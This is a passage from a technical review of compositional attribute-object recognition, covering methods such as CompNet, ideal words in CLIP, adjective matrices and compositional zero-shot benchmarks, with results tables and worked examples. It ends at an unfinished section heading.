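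Their system, CompNet, follows the design of Misra and colleagues but trains the image features, the separate classifiers and the composing network together. For comparison, they removed the composing part and multiplied the attribute and object probabilities. They also ran both versions on a smaller Instagram dataset and on photographs from Facebook Marketplace, where people had checked the test labels. The scores are average precision:

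| Dataset | Multiplied, seen pairs | Composed, seen pairs | Multiplied, unseen pairs | Composed, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Instagram set | 18.2 | 19.3 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Larger Instagram set | 27.6 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 28.8 |
| Marketplace | 47.5 | 50.1 | 41.9 | 46.9 |

Composing did better in every comparison, and by a larger margin on unseen pairs. On the larger Instagram set, CompNet was only 0.3 percentage points better than the other version at naming objects, and 0.3 points better at naming attributes. Its gain on pairs must therefore have come mostly from how it combined objects and attributes.

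But composing doesn't transfer to new pairs automatically. In the first version of CompNet, training could use any pair missing from a photograph's hashtags as a wrong answer. Unseen pairs therefore appeared only as wrong answers, and the network learned to give them low scores. Its average precision on unseen pairs in the smaller dataset was 5.3, worse than multiplication. When Radenovic and colleagues stopped using unseen pairs as wrong answers, average precision rose to 10.3. They then added training terms based on the exact rule, such as the probability of "dress" given that the attribute is "red", and it reached 11.2.

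Both methods also transferred much better with more data. The gap between seen and unseen pairs fell from 8.1 points to 0.9 for composing, and from 11.0 to 2.7 for multiplication. The larger dataset had more photographs, more words and many more pairs, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most. Uselis and colleagues' experiments, which varied them separately, suggest that it was the variety of pairs, because their models improved on new pairs when given more pairs but not when given more images of the same ones.

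Another problem with the hashtags was that if someone tagged a photograph with two objects and two attributes, training treated all four combinations as correct. Radenovic and colleagues acknowledge that this probably adds noise. The noise directly affects the composed classifiers, which learn from the pairs, so the comparison may if anything understate their advantage.

This experiment, like Misra and colleagues', compares a non-linear composing network with linear classifiers for attributes and objects. It is good evidence that composing beats the usual form of late fusion at scale, but weaker evidence that it beats multiplication with richer predictors like those Karthik and colleagues used.

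### Keeping purple apart from cauliflower

The remedy so far has been to let the object influence the judgement about the attribute, but Atzmon and colleagues argue for almost the opposite. People can recognise a purple cauliflower the first time they see one. A system that uses the object to judge the colour may get it wrong if it was trained only on white cauliflowers, because it will have learned that cauliflowers are white.

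Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise:

p(a, o | x) ∝ p(x | a, o) × p(a, o)

The last factor is how often the pair occurs. For purple cauliflowers in this training set it is zero, so the whole product is zero, however purple the cauliflower in the photograph. A system that followed the exact rule, with probabilities taken from the training data, would never give the right answer for this pair. The rule is exact only for the collection of images that the probabilities describe, and a test on unseen pairs uses a different collection.

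Atzmon and colleagues therefore drop the last factor and choose the pair that makes the image most likely, the one with the highest p(x | a, o). They justify this with a causal model in which an attribute and an object each produce some "core features", and these together produce the image. How often two labels occur together may depend on where someone took the photographs. For example, swans are white in Europe and black in Australia. But a black swan's colour and shape should produce an image in the same way in both places. In effect, the system looks for the attribute and object that someone would have had to set by hand to get this image, regardless of how often the two occur together.

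In practice, the system looks for the pair with the lowest value of

‖φₐ − hₐ‖² / σₐ² + ‖φₒ − hₒ‖² / σₒ² + ‖x − g(hₐ, hₒ)‖² / σₓ²

The first term measures how far the attribute features found in the image, φₐ, are from the prototype for that attribute, hₐ. The second does the same for the object. The third compares the image's features with those that the model predicts for the pair. Each σ sets how much variation to expect. Since g takes both prototypes as input, the model can allow, to some extent, for an attribute that looks different on different objects.

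The separation comes mainly from an extra penalty during training. The penalty is meant to ensure that, among purple things, the attribute features carry no information about whether the thing is a cabbage or a grape, and that, among cauliflowers, the object features carry no information about colour.

Atzmon and colleagues tested this on computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, with half of the 24 pairs missing from training:

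| Method | Seen pairs (%) | Unseen pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding whole pairs | 86 | 26 |
| Causal model | 84 | 47 |
| Multiplied scores | 85 | 19 |
| Multiplied scores with the penalty | 82 | 38 |

In both comparisons, accuracy on unseen pairs rose by about 20 points and accuracy on seen pairs fell by two or three. The visual product's 19 percent is surprisingly low, since colours and simple shapes should be easy to learn separately. When the program could choose only among unseen pairs, the same method got 62 percent right. It could evidently distinguish most of the new pairs from one another, but it tended to choose familiar ones when they were available, probably because the colour classifier also receives the shape. If all the purple objects in training were spheres, a cube's corners would count as evidence against purple. Separate classifiers are therefore not enough to keep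 colour and shape apart. A classifier needs to use shape for bananas and limes, but here that ability causes the errors.

Some theoretical results also support separation. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a pair's embedding is the sum of a vector for the attribute and a vector for the object, two training pairs for each attribute and each object are enough to recognise every other combination. A later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), argues that under standard training a model needs roughly this structure to transfer reliably, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. It finds the structure partly present in CLIP and two other families of image models, and the models with more of it recognised unseen combinations better. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) proves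 a related result for classifiers that add up one term for each attribute.

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models and found that accuracy usually dropped as the test images shared fewer properties with any training image. The strongest way to make a model handle properties separately is to give each one its own sub-network, but that adds many parameters. Their alternative shares most of the network across properties, and it improved accuracy by 23 percent over ordinary models with only 16 percent more parameters.

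### Fitting seen pairs or transferring to unseen ones

The results for separation are strong, but most of the experiments behind them use attributes that hardly depend on the noun. In a computer-generated image, a red cube and a red sphere are red in the same way. The proof about sums also assumes that an attribute contributes the same vector to every object. For the shop's fruit, going from unready to ready means changing green to yellow for a banana and yellow to green for a lime. In a space that records only colour and shape, no single vector for "ready" can represent both changes.

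Atzmon and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They mention white wine and small bears as cases where the adjective's meaning depends on the noun, and leave such cases to future work. They also doubt that words like "cute" or "sporty" correspond to a separate process in the world that their model could recover.

Their penalty doesn't strictly rule out noun dependence. It penalises attribute features that reveal whether a ready fruit is a banana or a lime, as colour would. But a feature that combined colour with shape and recorded only whether the fruit was ready would not be penalised. So a system could use the object to work out the attribute and still end up with one representation of "ready". To learn such a feature, however, it would need examples of both fruits in both states, and a test on unseen pairs leaves some of those out of training.

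Learning attributes and objects separately did more harm on real photographs. On the shoes in UT-Zappos, the penalty raised the causal model's accuracy on unseen pairs from 22.5 to 26.6 percent but lowered it on seen pairs from 45.5 to 39.7 percent. The causal model mislabelled leather ankle boots much more often than the method that embeds whole pairs, and tended to label them as suede or full-grain leather. Leather was the most common material in training, so guessing "leather" works well only if the test shoes have a similar mix of materials.

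The causal model's errors on unseen pairs also differed between the two datasets. When it got an unseen combination of colour and shape wrong, it still had the colour right in 82 percent of cases. When it got an unseen combination of material and shoe type wrong, it had the material right in only 14 percent of cases and the shoe type in 53 percent. Atzmon and colleagues suggest that materials are harder to recognise. Leather may also differ more in appearance between a boot and a sandal than red does between a cube and a sphere, which would be a mild case of noun dependence.

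The problem remains in vision-language models. *DIFFCZSL* (2026) warns that CLIP may match an image to the name of a pair by finding separate evidence for the attribute and the object, without modelling how one changes the other. Wang and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues, address this by feeding the recognised object into the part of the system that predicts the attribute.

Ideally, a system would consider the object when judging "ready" and ignore it when judging "purple", but co-occurrence in the training data doesn't show which words depend on the object. In the examples above, every cauliflower in the training set is white and every green banana is unready. A system that ignores both patterns will misjudge whether bananas are ready, and one that relies on both will fail to recognise the purple cauliflower.

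## Combining adjectives and nouns as vectors and matrices

The cheapest way to get an embedding for "white elephant" is to add two others together:

v(white elephant) = v(white) + v(elephant)

With one vector for each attribute and one for each object, a system can build an embedding for every pair in MIT-States, including the pairs it has no pictures of. Addition is the strict kind of reuse in vector form, because "white" contributes the same thing to every noun. The price is that the noun often cancels out. For any noun n,

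v(grey n) − v(white n) = v(grey) + v(n) − v(white) − v(n) = v(grey) − v(white)

So "grey hair" is exactly as far from "white hair" as "grey cloud" is from "white cloud". The students in Medin and Shoben's study judged grey closer to white for hair and closer to black for clouds, and no choice of vectors can produce distances that match these judgements.

Something similar happens when a system matches captions to an image. Let x be the image's embedding, and let the score be the plain dot product, without dividing by the lengths:

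x · v(white n) − x · v(grey n) = x · [v(white) − v(grey)]

Again, the noun in the caption can't affect the choice of adjective. If "white elephant" scores higher than "grey elephant" for a photograph, then "white wall" scores higher than "grey wall" for the same photograph. The object in the photograph can still affect the choice, because photographs of an elephant and a wall have different embeddings. For example, an image encoder could place a photograph of a beige elephant closer to "white" than a photograph of a beige wall.

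The noun does matter in the dot product between two phrases. Whether "grey n" is more similar to "white n" or to "black n" depends on the sign of

[v(grey) + v(n)] · [v(white) − v(black)]

If v(hair) is closer to v(white) and v(cloud) is closer to v(black), the result can differ between the two nouns. Scaling the vectors to unit length, as the cosine does, also makes the result depend on the noun, because the length of v(white) + v(n) depends on the angle between v(white) and v(n).

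A small invented example shows both effects. Let white be (1, 1), grey (0, 1) and black (−1, 1), and let hair be (2, 0) and cloud (−2, 0). The image is at (1, 1).

| Phrase | Vector | Cosine with the grey phrase | Dot product with the image | Cosine with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White hair | (3, 1) | 0.99 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Grey hair | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Black hair | (1, 1) | 0.95 | 2 | 1.00 |
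| White cloud | (−1, 1) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Grey cloud | (−2, 1) | 1 | −1 | −0.32 |
| Black cloud | (−3, 1) | 0.99 | −2 | −0.45 |

For both nouns, the grey phrase is at a distance of 1 from the white phrase and from the black phrase. By cosine, though, grey hair is closer to white hair, and grey cloud is closer to black cloud. The adjective chosen for the image can also depend on the measure. The dot product is highest for "white" with both nouns, while the cosine is highest for "black" with hair and "white" with clouds.

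So addition allows some noun dependence. But the reversal here happens because two vectors whose tips are a fixed distance apart form a narrower angle when they are longer. It has nothing to do with ageing or storms, and the example works only because the hair and cloud vectors were chosen for it. A real system has one vector for "hair", which would also have to produce the right side effects for "curly", "wet" and "red".

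### "Ideal words" in CLIP

CLIP's text encoder takes in a whole caption at once, so nothing forces its embedding of "white elephant" to be a sum. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, measured how close it comes. They embedded a caption for every combination of attribute a and object o, and looked for the sums that fit best:

u(a, o) ≈ u₀ + uₐ + uₒ

Here u₀ is the average of all the captions' embeddings. The attribute vector uₐ is the average embedding of the captions that contain the attribute, minus u₀, and the object vector uₒ is calculated the same way. If the captions combine blue, red and green with bike and house, the vector for "green" is the average of the embeddings of "a green bike" and "a green house", minus the average of all six. Trager and colleagues call such vectors ideal words, and prove that they give the smallest possible squared error.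 The ideal word for "green" differs from CLIP's embedding of the word on its own, because it is what "green" adds to a caption's embedding on average.

The fit is good but far from exact. For MIT-States, the squared distance from a caption's embedding to its sum averaged 0.23, compared with 0.78 between the embeddings of two captions. For the shoes in UT-Zappos, the figures were 0.16 and 0.58. Some of the fit comes from the wording alone, since captions that share the word "green" share part of their input. A text encoder with random weights gave 0.04 and 0.10 for MIT-States, and 0.10 and 0.14 for the shoes. As a share of the average squared distance between captions, the error fell with training from 40 to 29 percent for MIT-States and from 71 to 28 percent for the shoes. Trained encoders also showed the pattern where captions shared no words, as with "king", "queen", "man" and "woman",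 but the random encoder did not.

The sums fit worse when one of the phrases has a special meaning. Trager and colleagues compared small sets of four phrases, two adjectives with two nouns:

| Adjectives | Nouns, with a special phrase | Error | Nouns, without one | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm, cold | shoulder, tea | 0.169 | shower, tea | 0.086 |
| big, small | apple, orange | 0.158 | banana, orange | 0.102 |
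| black, green | Friday, day | 0.225 | car, bike | 0.053 |
| hot, cold | pepper, pizza | 0.107 | pasta, pizza | 0.058 |

These are mostly idioms and names, such as "cold shoulder" and "Black Friday", so they resemble the stadium sense of "white elephant" more than the animal sense. The comparison shows that CLIP's text embeddings respond to context, but it doesn't show that they respond when a noun only changes the shade a colour word refers to, as in "red hair".

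Averaging can also remove an unwanted meaning. "Green house" is close to "greenhouse", and this affected the pictures Stable Diffusion drew for the phrase. When Trager and colleagues replaced the phrase with a sum of ideal words, computed from five colours and four objects, the pictures showed houses that were green. When they computed "green" from "house" alone and amplified it, the pictures looked more like greenhouses.

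The same averaging would remove adjustments that a listener needs. An ideal "white" computed from snow, shirts, wine and elephants keeps only what they have in common. Trager and colleagues note that people interpret words in context, but that language would be impractical if words had no stable meaning. As a compromise, they let a network learn from context and then replace its embeddings with sums where that helps.

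Whether it helps in recognising photographs depends on the dataset. Trager and colleagues gave CLIP three kinds of label: a full caption for each pair, separate captions for the attribute and the object, and ideal words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| What CLIP had to get right | Full captions | Separate captions | Ideal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute, MIT-States | 16.2 | 19.3 | 21.4 |
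| Object, MIT-States | 47.8 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Both, MIT-States | 7.7 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Attribute, UT-Zappos | 17.1 | 10.3 | 19.2 |
| Object, UT-Zappos | 55.7 | 51.0 | 55.3 |
| Both, UT-Zappos | 12.4 | 8.4 | 10.8 |

They don't scale the sums back to unit length, so the limit on plain dot products applies in full, and the noun in a label cannot change which attribute fits an image best. On MIT-States, CLIP nevertheless recognised attributes better this way than with full captions. The text encoder's adjustments to a word like "old" for particular nouns may have hurt accuracy more often than they helped. But averaging over 245 captions also smooths out the quirks of individual captions, which could raise accuracy even if some of the adjustments were right. The MIT-States labels are also poor evidence about attributes.

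The sums also turn out to be late fusion in another form. CLIP converts scores into probabilities with exponentials, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

p(a, o | x) ∝ exp(x · uₐ) × exp(x · uₒ)

Trager and colleagues prove that caption embeddings are exact sums if and only if the attribute and the object are independent given the image, which is what the visual product assumes. They also prove a converse to the limit on dot products: if the noun never changes the ranking of the attributes, for images in every possible direction, the embeddings must be sums. For a single image, ideal words give the same answer as full captions under a much weaker condition, that the same attribute ranks first whatever the noun and the same object ranks first whatever the attribute.

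### One matrix per adjective

Formal semanticists who gave up on intersection often followed Montague in treating an adjective as a function, which takes the meaning of a noun and returns the meaning of the phrase. Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, turned this into something a computer can learn. A noun is a vector v, an adjective is a matrix B, and the phrase is their product:

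p = Bv

A matrix is a grid of multipliers, and it can move two nouns in opposite directions. The shop's fruit from the earlier example shows how. Each fruit has a colour (+1 for green, −1 for yellow) and a shape (+1 for long, −1 for round). Let "ready" be this rule:

new colour = 0 × colour − 1 × shape

new shape = 0 × colour + 1 × shape

The matrix has rows (0, −1) and (0, 1). In each vector, the first number gives the colour (1 for green, −1 for yellow) and the second gives the fruit (1 for banana, −1 for lime). The matrix turns an unripe green banana, (1, 1), into a yellow banana, (−1, 1), and an unripe yellow lime, (−1, −1), into a green lime, (1, −1). The same matrix lowers the banana's colour value by 2 and raises the lime's by 2.

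Distances between phrases now depend on the noun too, because it no longer cancels. If G and W are the matrices for "grey" and "white", the difference between "grey n" and "white n" is (G − W)v(n).

A matrix is still limited by the information in the noun vectors. The rule above would make a ready lemon green, because lemons are about as round as limes. To fix that, the vectors would need another entry on which lemons and limes differ. Because the rule is linear, it also treats similar nouns similarly, as Misra and colleagues hoped a modifier would, but this can cause errors when two similar fruits ripen to different colours.

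Baroni and Zamparelli built noun vectors from 2.83 billion words of English text. They counted which words occurred in the same sentences as each noun and compressed the counts to 300 numbers. They did the same for whole phrases. The vector for "red cover" was close to those for "black cover", "hardback" and "red label". For each of 36 adjectives, including "white", "black", "red" and "green", they fitted the matrix that best turned the noun vectors into the phrase vectors.

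To test a matrix, they left one phrase out of the fitting, predicted its vector and ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by how close they were to the prediction. A perfect prediction would put the phrase's observed vector at rank 1. They did this for 26,440 phrases:

| Method | Rank reached by the best quarter | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix per adjective | 17 | 170 |
| Addition | 27 | 257 |
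| Noun vector alone | 72 | 448 |
| Multiplying entry by entry | 279 | 1,000 or worse |
| One shared rule for all adjectives | 629 | 1,000 or worse |
| Adjective vector alone | 1,000 or worse | 1,000 or worse |

Representing adjectives as matrices worked best. Adding the adjective and noun vectors came a respectable second, even though the noun vector cancels out of the difference between "grey n" and "white n" and so cannot affect the distance between them. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry does let the noun affect that distance, but it did much worse, so a method evidently has to capture the noun's effect correctly as well as allow for it.

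Emiliano Guevara's shared rule is p = Au + Bv, where u is the adjective's vector and the matrices A and B are the same for all adjectives. The noun term Bv cancels just as v(n) did, although the rule looks more flexible than addition. The rule had performed better in Guevara's own tests, and Baroni and Zamparelli note that he trained it on a wider range of adjectives.

The matrices did best on very common adjectives with many senses, such as "new" (median rank 34) and "large" (82). Baroni and Zamparelli hoped that a single matrix for "green" could link physical nouns to colour, as in "green chair", and abstract nouns to politics, as in "green initiative". They didn't test this directly, and the better results for common adjectives could also be due to having more training phrases. For 27 percent of the phrases, the observed vector was not among the 1,000 nearest to the predicted one. Some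 of these misses may come from poor observed vectors, since rare phrases such as "historical thing" had strange neighbours.

The drawback of this approach is that nothing learned about one adjective carries over to another, so a learner who met a new colour word would have to estimate its whole matrix from new examples. Baroni and Zamparelli had between about 200 and 1,300 phrases from which to estimate the 90,000 entries in each matrix.

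### White towels, white wine and former bassists

In *First-order vs. higher-order modification in distributional semantics*, Boleda, Vecchi and colleagues (2012) asked whether these methods can handle classificatory colour words. Two linguists sorted 369 colour phrases into 239 intersective ones, such as "white towel", and 130 that the paper calls subsective, such as "white wine" and "green politics". White wine, for example, is wine but isn't white. The subsective group included 17 idioms.

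In principle, even a fixed vector for "white" might capture its meaning in "white wine". The vector pools every use of the word, so it has links to "snow" and "milky" as well as to "straw" and "yellow". Combining it with "wine" could strengthen the links to "straw" and "yellow" and weaken the others. On this view, the learner stores one broad entry for "white", and the noun determines which parts of it apply.

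In the vectors observed in text, intersective phrases were closer to their adjective than subsective phrases were, but both kinds were about equally close to their noun. The words around "white towel" are more like those around "white" in general than the words around "white wine" are.

The next table shows how well each method predicted the observed vectors. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of phrase, in standard deviations. A positive number means that phrases like "white towel" were easier to predict than phrases like "white wine".

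| Method | Median rank of the observed phrase | Advantage of intersective phrases |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix per adjective | 1 | 0.16 (not reliable) |
| Addition, after scaling to unit length | 11 | 0.40 |
| Multiplying entry by entry | 111 | 0.40 |
| One shared rule for all adjectives | 1,940 | 0.46 |

Only the matrices handled phrases like "white wine" about as well as phrases like "white towel", as one would expect if the noun largely determines what "white" means in "white wine". However, the comparison favours the matrices because the colour phrases were among the examples used to fit them, as Boleda and colleagues say in a footnote. Their median rank of 1 therefore partly reflects fitting to the answers. Addition and multiplication did not have this advantage. The neighbours of the predicted vectors are still suggestive. For "green politics", the matrix gave "environmental movement"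 and "political agenda", whereas multiplication gave "pleasant land" and "green business".

Boleda and colleagues also looked at 1,200 phrases with adjectives such as "former" and "possible", which don't describe a quality of the thing itself. The vectors for these phrases were close to the noun's vector and far from the adjective's, unlike those for either kind of colour phrase. The matrices reproduced that pattern, but they predicted these phrases less accurately than the intersective colour phrases. Phrases like "white wine" and phrases like "former bassist" therefore behaved differently, whereas a theory that puts both in one non-intersective class would have predicted that they behave alike.

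All of this concerns which words a phrase appears with in text. A vector can place "white wine" near other drinks without encoding the wine's straw-yellow colour, so a system that models these patterns well may still be unable to pick out the right bottle in a photograph.

### Attributes as operators on images

*Attributes as Operators* (Nagarajan and Grauman, 2018) applied the matrix approach to photographs three years before CLIP. Nagarajan and Grauman argued that "dog" has a fairly clear visual prototype, while "fluffy" has none until we know whether it describes a dog or a pillow. They represented each object as a vector o, initialised as an ordinary word embedding, and each attribute a as a matrix Mₐ. They computed the embedding of a pair as Mₐo and used a small network f to map the image x into the same space.

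Training compared the distance d from the image to its correct pair with the distance to a wrong pair, (a′, o′), and tried to minimise

max(0, d(f(x), Mₐo) − d(f(x), Mₐ′o′) + 0.5)

The result is zero once the correct pair is closer than the wrong one by at least 0.5. Nagarajan and Grauman then added constraints based on how attributes behave in language:

- Recovery: a classifier must be able to tell from Mₐo which attribute and which object went into it.
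- Order: a ripe sliced banana must come out the same as a sliced ripe banana.
- Swapping: undoing "sliced" on an image's embedding and applying "ripe" must give something closer to "ripe banana" than to "sliced banana".
- Opposites: applying "sharp" and then "blunt" must give back the original object.

The table shows percentage accuracy on images of unseen pairs. The program chose either among the unseen pairs only or among all pairs.

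| Method | MIT-States, unseen only | MIT-States, all pairs | UT-Zappos, unseen only | UT-Zappos, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied scores | 13.9 | 2.8 | 49.9 | 4.8 |
| Composed classifiers (Misra and colleagues) | 12.5 | 3.1 | 40.3 | 2.1 |
| Composed word vectors | 14.8 | 5.7 | 37.4 | 9.4 |
| Operators | 12.0 | 11.4 | 33.2 | 23.4 |

The other methods did better when the unseen pairs were the only options, but much worse when familiar pairs were also available. Nagarajan and Grauman consider the easier test misleading. For example, "young iguana" was the only unseen pair that included "iguana", so a program could label every young iguana correctly by recognising iguanas and ignoring their age.

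The operators' lead came more from constraints added in training than from the matrices. With the distance rule alone, the system got 2.1 percent on MIT-States when choosing among all pairs, less than the composed word vectors. Adding the recovery constraint brought this to 9.5 percent, and adding the order and swapping constraints together brought it to 11.4. On the shoes, the recovery constraint raised accuracy from 13.1 to 26.5 percent, and the order constraint raised it to 29.7. The full version in the table, which also includes swapping, scored lower than that. The other methods were trained without these constraints, so the experiment doesn't show how well plain vectors would have done with them.

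The constraint on opposites lowered accuracy slightly. Nagarajan and Grauman suggest that "ripe" may not be the visual inverse of "unripe", since undoing one colour change isn't the same as making the other. The constraint also gives the wrong result for a typical banana, which is already yellow. Making it ripe and then unripe should produce a green banana, but the constraint requires the result to match the original yellow one.

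### Do images add up?

Ideal words describe CLIP's caption embeddings, and anyone can write a caption for every attribute-object pair. Photographs are noisier, and many pairs have none. In *Not Only Text*, Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) asked whether image embeddings still have the same structure. Embeddings of unit length lie on a sphere, so Berasi and colleagues used a form of addition that accounts for its curvature. They found that they could recognise attribute-object pairs better with this method than with ordinary addition in flat space.

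In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) asked whether adding the directions is necessary. Using the same method, they averaged the embeddings of training images labelled "sliced", relative to the overall mean, to get a direction for "sliced", and did the same for each object. They then scored test images in two ways. The first added the directions for "sliced" and "banana" and compared the image with the sum. The second compared the image with each direction separately and added the two scores.

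With plain dot products, adding the separate attribute and object scores would give the same result as comparing the image with the combined vector, because x · (a + o) = x · a + x · o. The results differ because Vaish and colleagues use cosines for the separate scores and return the added directions to the sphere before comparing. This brings back the distinction between hair and clouds in the invented example, since the object in the label can influence which attribute the program chooses when it uses a combined vector, but not when it scores the attribute separately.

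For the larger of their two CLIP models, accuracy on unseen pairs was as follows, in percent, with every possible pair as a candidate:

| Dataset | Caption for the pair | Directions added | Directions scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 8.0 | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| VAW-CZSL (everyday scenes) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Clothing16K | 94.8 | 63.8 | 95.4 |
| UT-Zappos | 21.9 | 29.5 | 18.0 |

The method that chooses the attribute independently of the object did best on three of the four datasets. The same was true of the other four models tested, including DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. The object's influence through the combined vector apparently did not help.

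The shoes are the exception, and they are also where materials and shoe types are most closely tied. One explanation could be that leather has to be judged differently on a boot and on a sandal. Vaish and colleagues suggest instead that photographs of shoes are so alike that their embeddings crowd into a small region. They tested this by "whitening" the embeddings, which stretches the space so that the embeddings vary about equally in every direction. Separate scoring rose from 18.0 to 24.4 percent, but adding directions also rose, to 36.8 percent. Only a variant of separate scoring, which compares the image with the average embedding for each attribute and object, matched that result. So crowding explains part of the exception, and some dependence of material on shoe type could explain the rest.

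Uselis and colleagues found that more additive models do better on unseen combinations. They measured additivity by R², the share of the variation in a model's image embeddings that sums can account for, where 1 is perfect. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers on 10 percent of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on held-out combinations. A network with random weights had the lowest R² and the lowest accuracy. The link is a correlation across models, so better training could be raising both R² and accuracy. One of the datasets also varied only the shape, orientation, position, size and colour of simple figures, which leaves little room for an adjective's meaning to depend on the noun.

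Even a perfect R² would not mean that an attribute looks the same on every object. Embeddings are the output of a large non-linear network, which could shift the embeddings of a lemon and a coffee cherry by the same vector as they ripen, although one turns yellow and the other red. The embeddings would then be additive because the image encoder had already adjusted for the type of fruit.

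## Recognising unseen attribute-object pairs

Many of the experiments described so far trained a system on some attribute-object pairs and tested it on others. Researchers call this task compositional zero-shot learning. Every attribute and every object in the test also occurs in training, but some of the pairs do not. In an example from Li and colleagues, a system that has learned from green bottles and yellow pears should recognise a green pear.

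Most papers use three datasets. One is MIT-States, despite its noisy labels. UT-Zappos contains photographs of shoes, each labelled with a material, such as leather or satin, and a type of shoe, such as sandals. C-GQA is based on a Stanford dataset for answering questions about pictures, and its pairs come from everyday scenes. Wang and colleagues give their sizes:

| | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
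|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 115 | 16 | 413 |
| Objects | 245 | 12 | 674 |
| Possible pairs | 28,175 | 192 | 278,362 |
| Pairs seen in training | 1,262 | 83 | 5,592 |
| Training photographs | 30,338 | 22,998 | 26,920 |
| Unseen pairs in the test | 400 | 18 | 923 |
| Test photographs | 12,995 | 2,914 | 5,098 |

UT-Zappos has about 277 training photographs for each seen pair, and C-GQA has about five.

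In closed-world testing, a system chooses among the seen pairs and the unseen pairs in the test, a total of 6,515 candidates for C-GQA. In open-world testing, it considers all 278,362 possible pairs, though researchers often filter out the least plausible ones first.

"Unseen" refers only to this training. In *Learning Clustering-based Prototypes for Compositional Zero-shot Learning*, Qu, Wei and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some of the unseen pairs may have appeared in the web data on which CLIP was originally trained.

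### How the scores work

Systems tend to favour the pairs they were trained on. Suppose "wet cat" is an unseen pair, and a system shown a wet cat gives a score of 0.30 to the seen pair "wet dog" and 0.28 to "wet cat". Adding 0.03 to the score of every unseen pair corrects this answer, but it may also make the system label some wet dogs as wet cats.

Researchers therefore test a system at every value of the bias. At each value they record S, the accuracy on photographs of seen pairs, and U, the accuracy on photographs of unseen pairs. The harmonic mean combines the two:

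HM = 2SU / (S + U)

The harmonic mean of seen-pair accuracy (S) and unseen-pair accuracy (U) is high only if both are high, and papers report its best value. They also plot U against S and report the area under the curve (AUC), which most treat as the main score. A perfect system would score 100, but one that got half of each group right at every bias setting would score only 25, so a low AUC is not quite as bad as it looks.

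Papers usually also list the highest S and the highest U, but no single bias gives both. In closed-world C-GQA, the highest accuracies for CLEAR, Li and colleagues' system, are 45.5 percent on seen pairs and 41.9 percent on unseen pairs. Together these would give a harmonic mean of 43.6, but the best CLEAR reaches at a single bias is 34.9.

U is highest when the bias is so large that the model can't choose any seen pair. Measuring it this way is therefore the same kind of test as letting the model choose only among unseen pairs, which Nagarajan and Grauman considered misleading. Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, defend this test for C-GQA, where the model must still distinguish the right pair from 922 wrong unseen pairs. UT-Zappos has only 17 wrong unseen pairs.

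Accuracy depends heavily on the number of competing pairs. Plain CLIP isn't trained on these datasets, so it shouldn't favour seen or unseen pairs. *DIFFCZSL* lists CLIP's highest accuracy on C-GQA as 25.0 percent for unseen pairs and 7.5 percent for seen ones, probably because each seen pair has more competitors (5,591). A high U therefore doesn't show by itself that a system transfers well to new pairs.

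The same effect explains a pattern in open-world results, where every possible pair is a candidate. CLEAR's highest accuracy on unseen pairs (U) on C-GQA falls from 41.9 to 11.5 percent in this setting, but its highest accuracy on seen pairs (S) stays at about 45 percent, because only seen pairs can be predicted at the end of the curve where S is highest.

### Telling the attribute predictor about the object

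CANet, the system that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, lets the object change the attribute's embedding:

1. It compares the image with the word embedding of every object and picks the best match, such as "cat".
2. It combines the word embedding of "cat" with the embedding of the image.
3. One network, the hyper learner, turns this combination into a list of multipliers, λ.
4. A second network, the base learner, uses λ to adjust the word embedding of every attribute.
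5. It compares the image with each adjusted attribute.

Each layer of the base learner turns its input v into

(Wv + b) ⊙ λ

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. W and b are the same for every photograph, while λ depends on the recognised object and the image. "Wet" therefore gets one embedding for a cat and another for an apple. The weakness is that an error in the first step carries over to the rest. Wang and colleagues show a photograph of a sheep lying down, which few training photographs of sheep include. CANet took the sheep for an elephant and then looked for attributes that would suit an elephant.

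CPF, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the attribute embeddings fixed and changes which parts of the image count. It divides the image into small patches and builds an object feature, vₒ, from a summary of the whole image and the patches that best match the likely object names. It then weights each patch pᵢ by its similarity to the object feature and adds up the results to get an attribute feature, vₐ:

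weightᵢ = exp(vₒ · pᵢ / √D) / Σⱼ exp(vₒ · pⱼ / √D)

vₐ = Σᵢ weightᵢ × pᵢ

D is the number of entries in each embedding. The patches in this step come from earlier layers of the image network, which keep more fine detail. If a wet cat is sitting on a dry rug, the cat's patches should get most of the weight, so the rug should have little effect on the score for "wet". Finally, CPF adds the attribute score, the object score and a score for the whole pair.

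CPF calculates vₒ from the image before it considers any candidate pair, so "ripe" gets the same attribute score in "ripe banana" as in "ripe lime". Wu and colleagues present this score as an estimate of p(a | o, x), the probability of an attribute given the object and the image, but it is still an estimate of p(a | x), the term used in the visual product. CPF does have a better way of estimating that term. CANet also uses the same attribute scores for every candidate, because it adjusts the attributes to a single recognised object.

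As with the visual product, this matters when the object is unclear from the image, as in the close-up of peel that could be an unripe banana or a ripe lime. The exact rule would score "ripe" twice, once assuming the fruit is a banana and once assuming it is a lime. CPF and CANet can make this distinction only through their scores for whole pairs.

### Several prototypes or several cues

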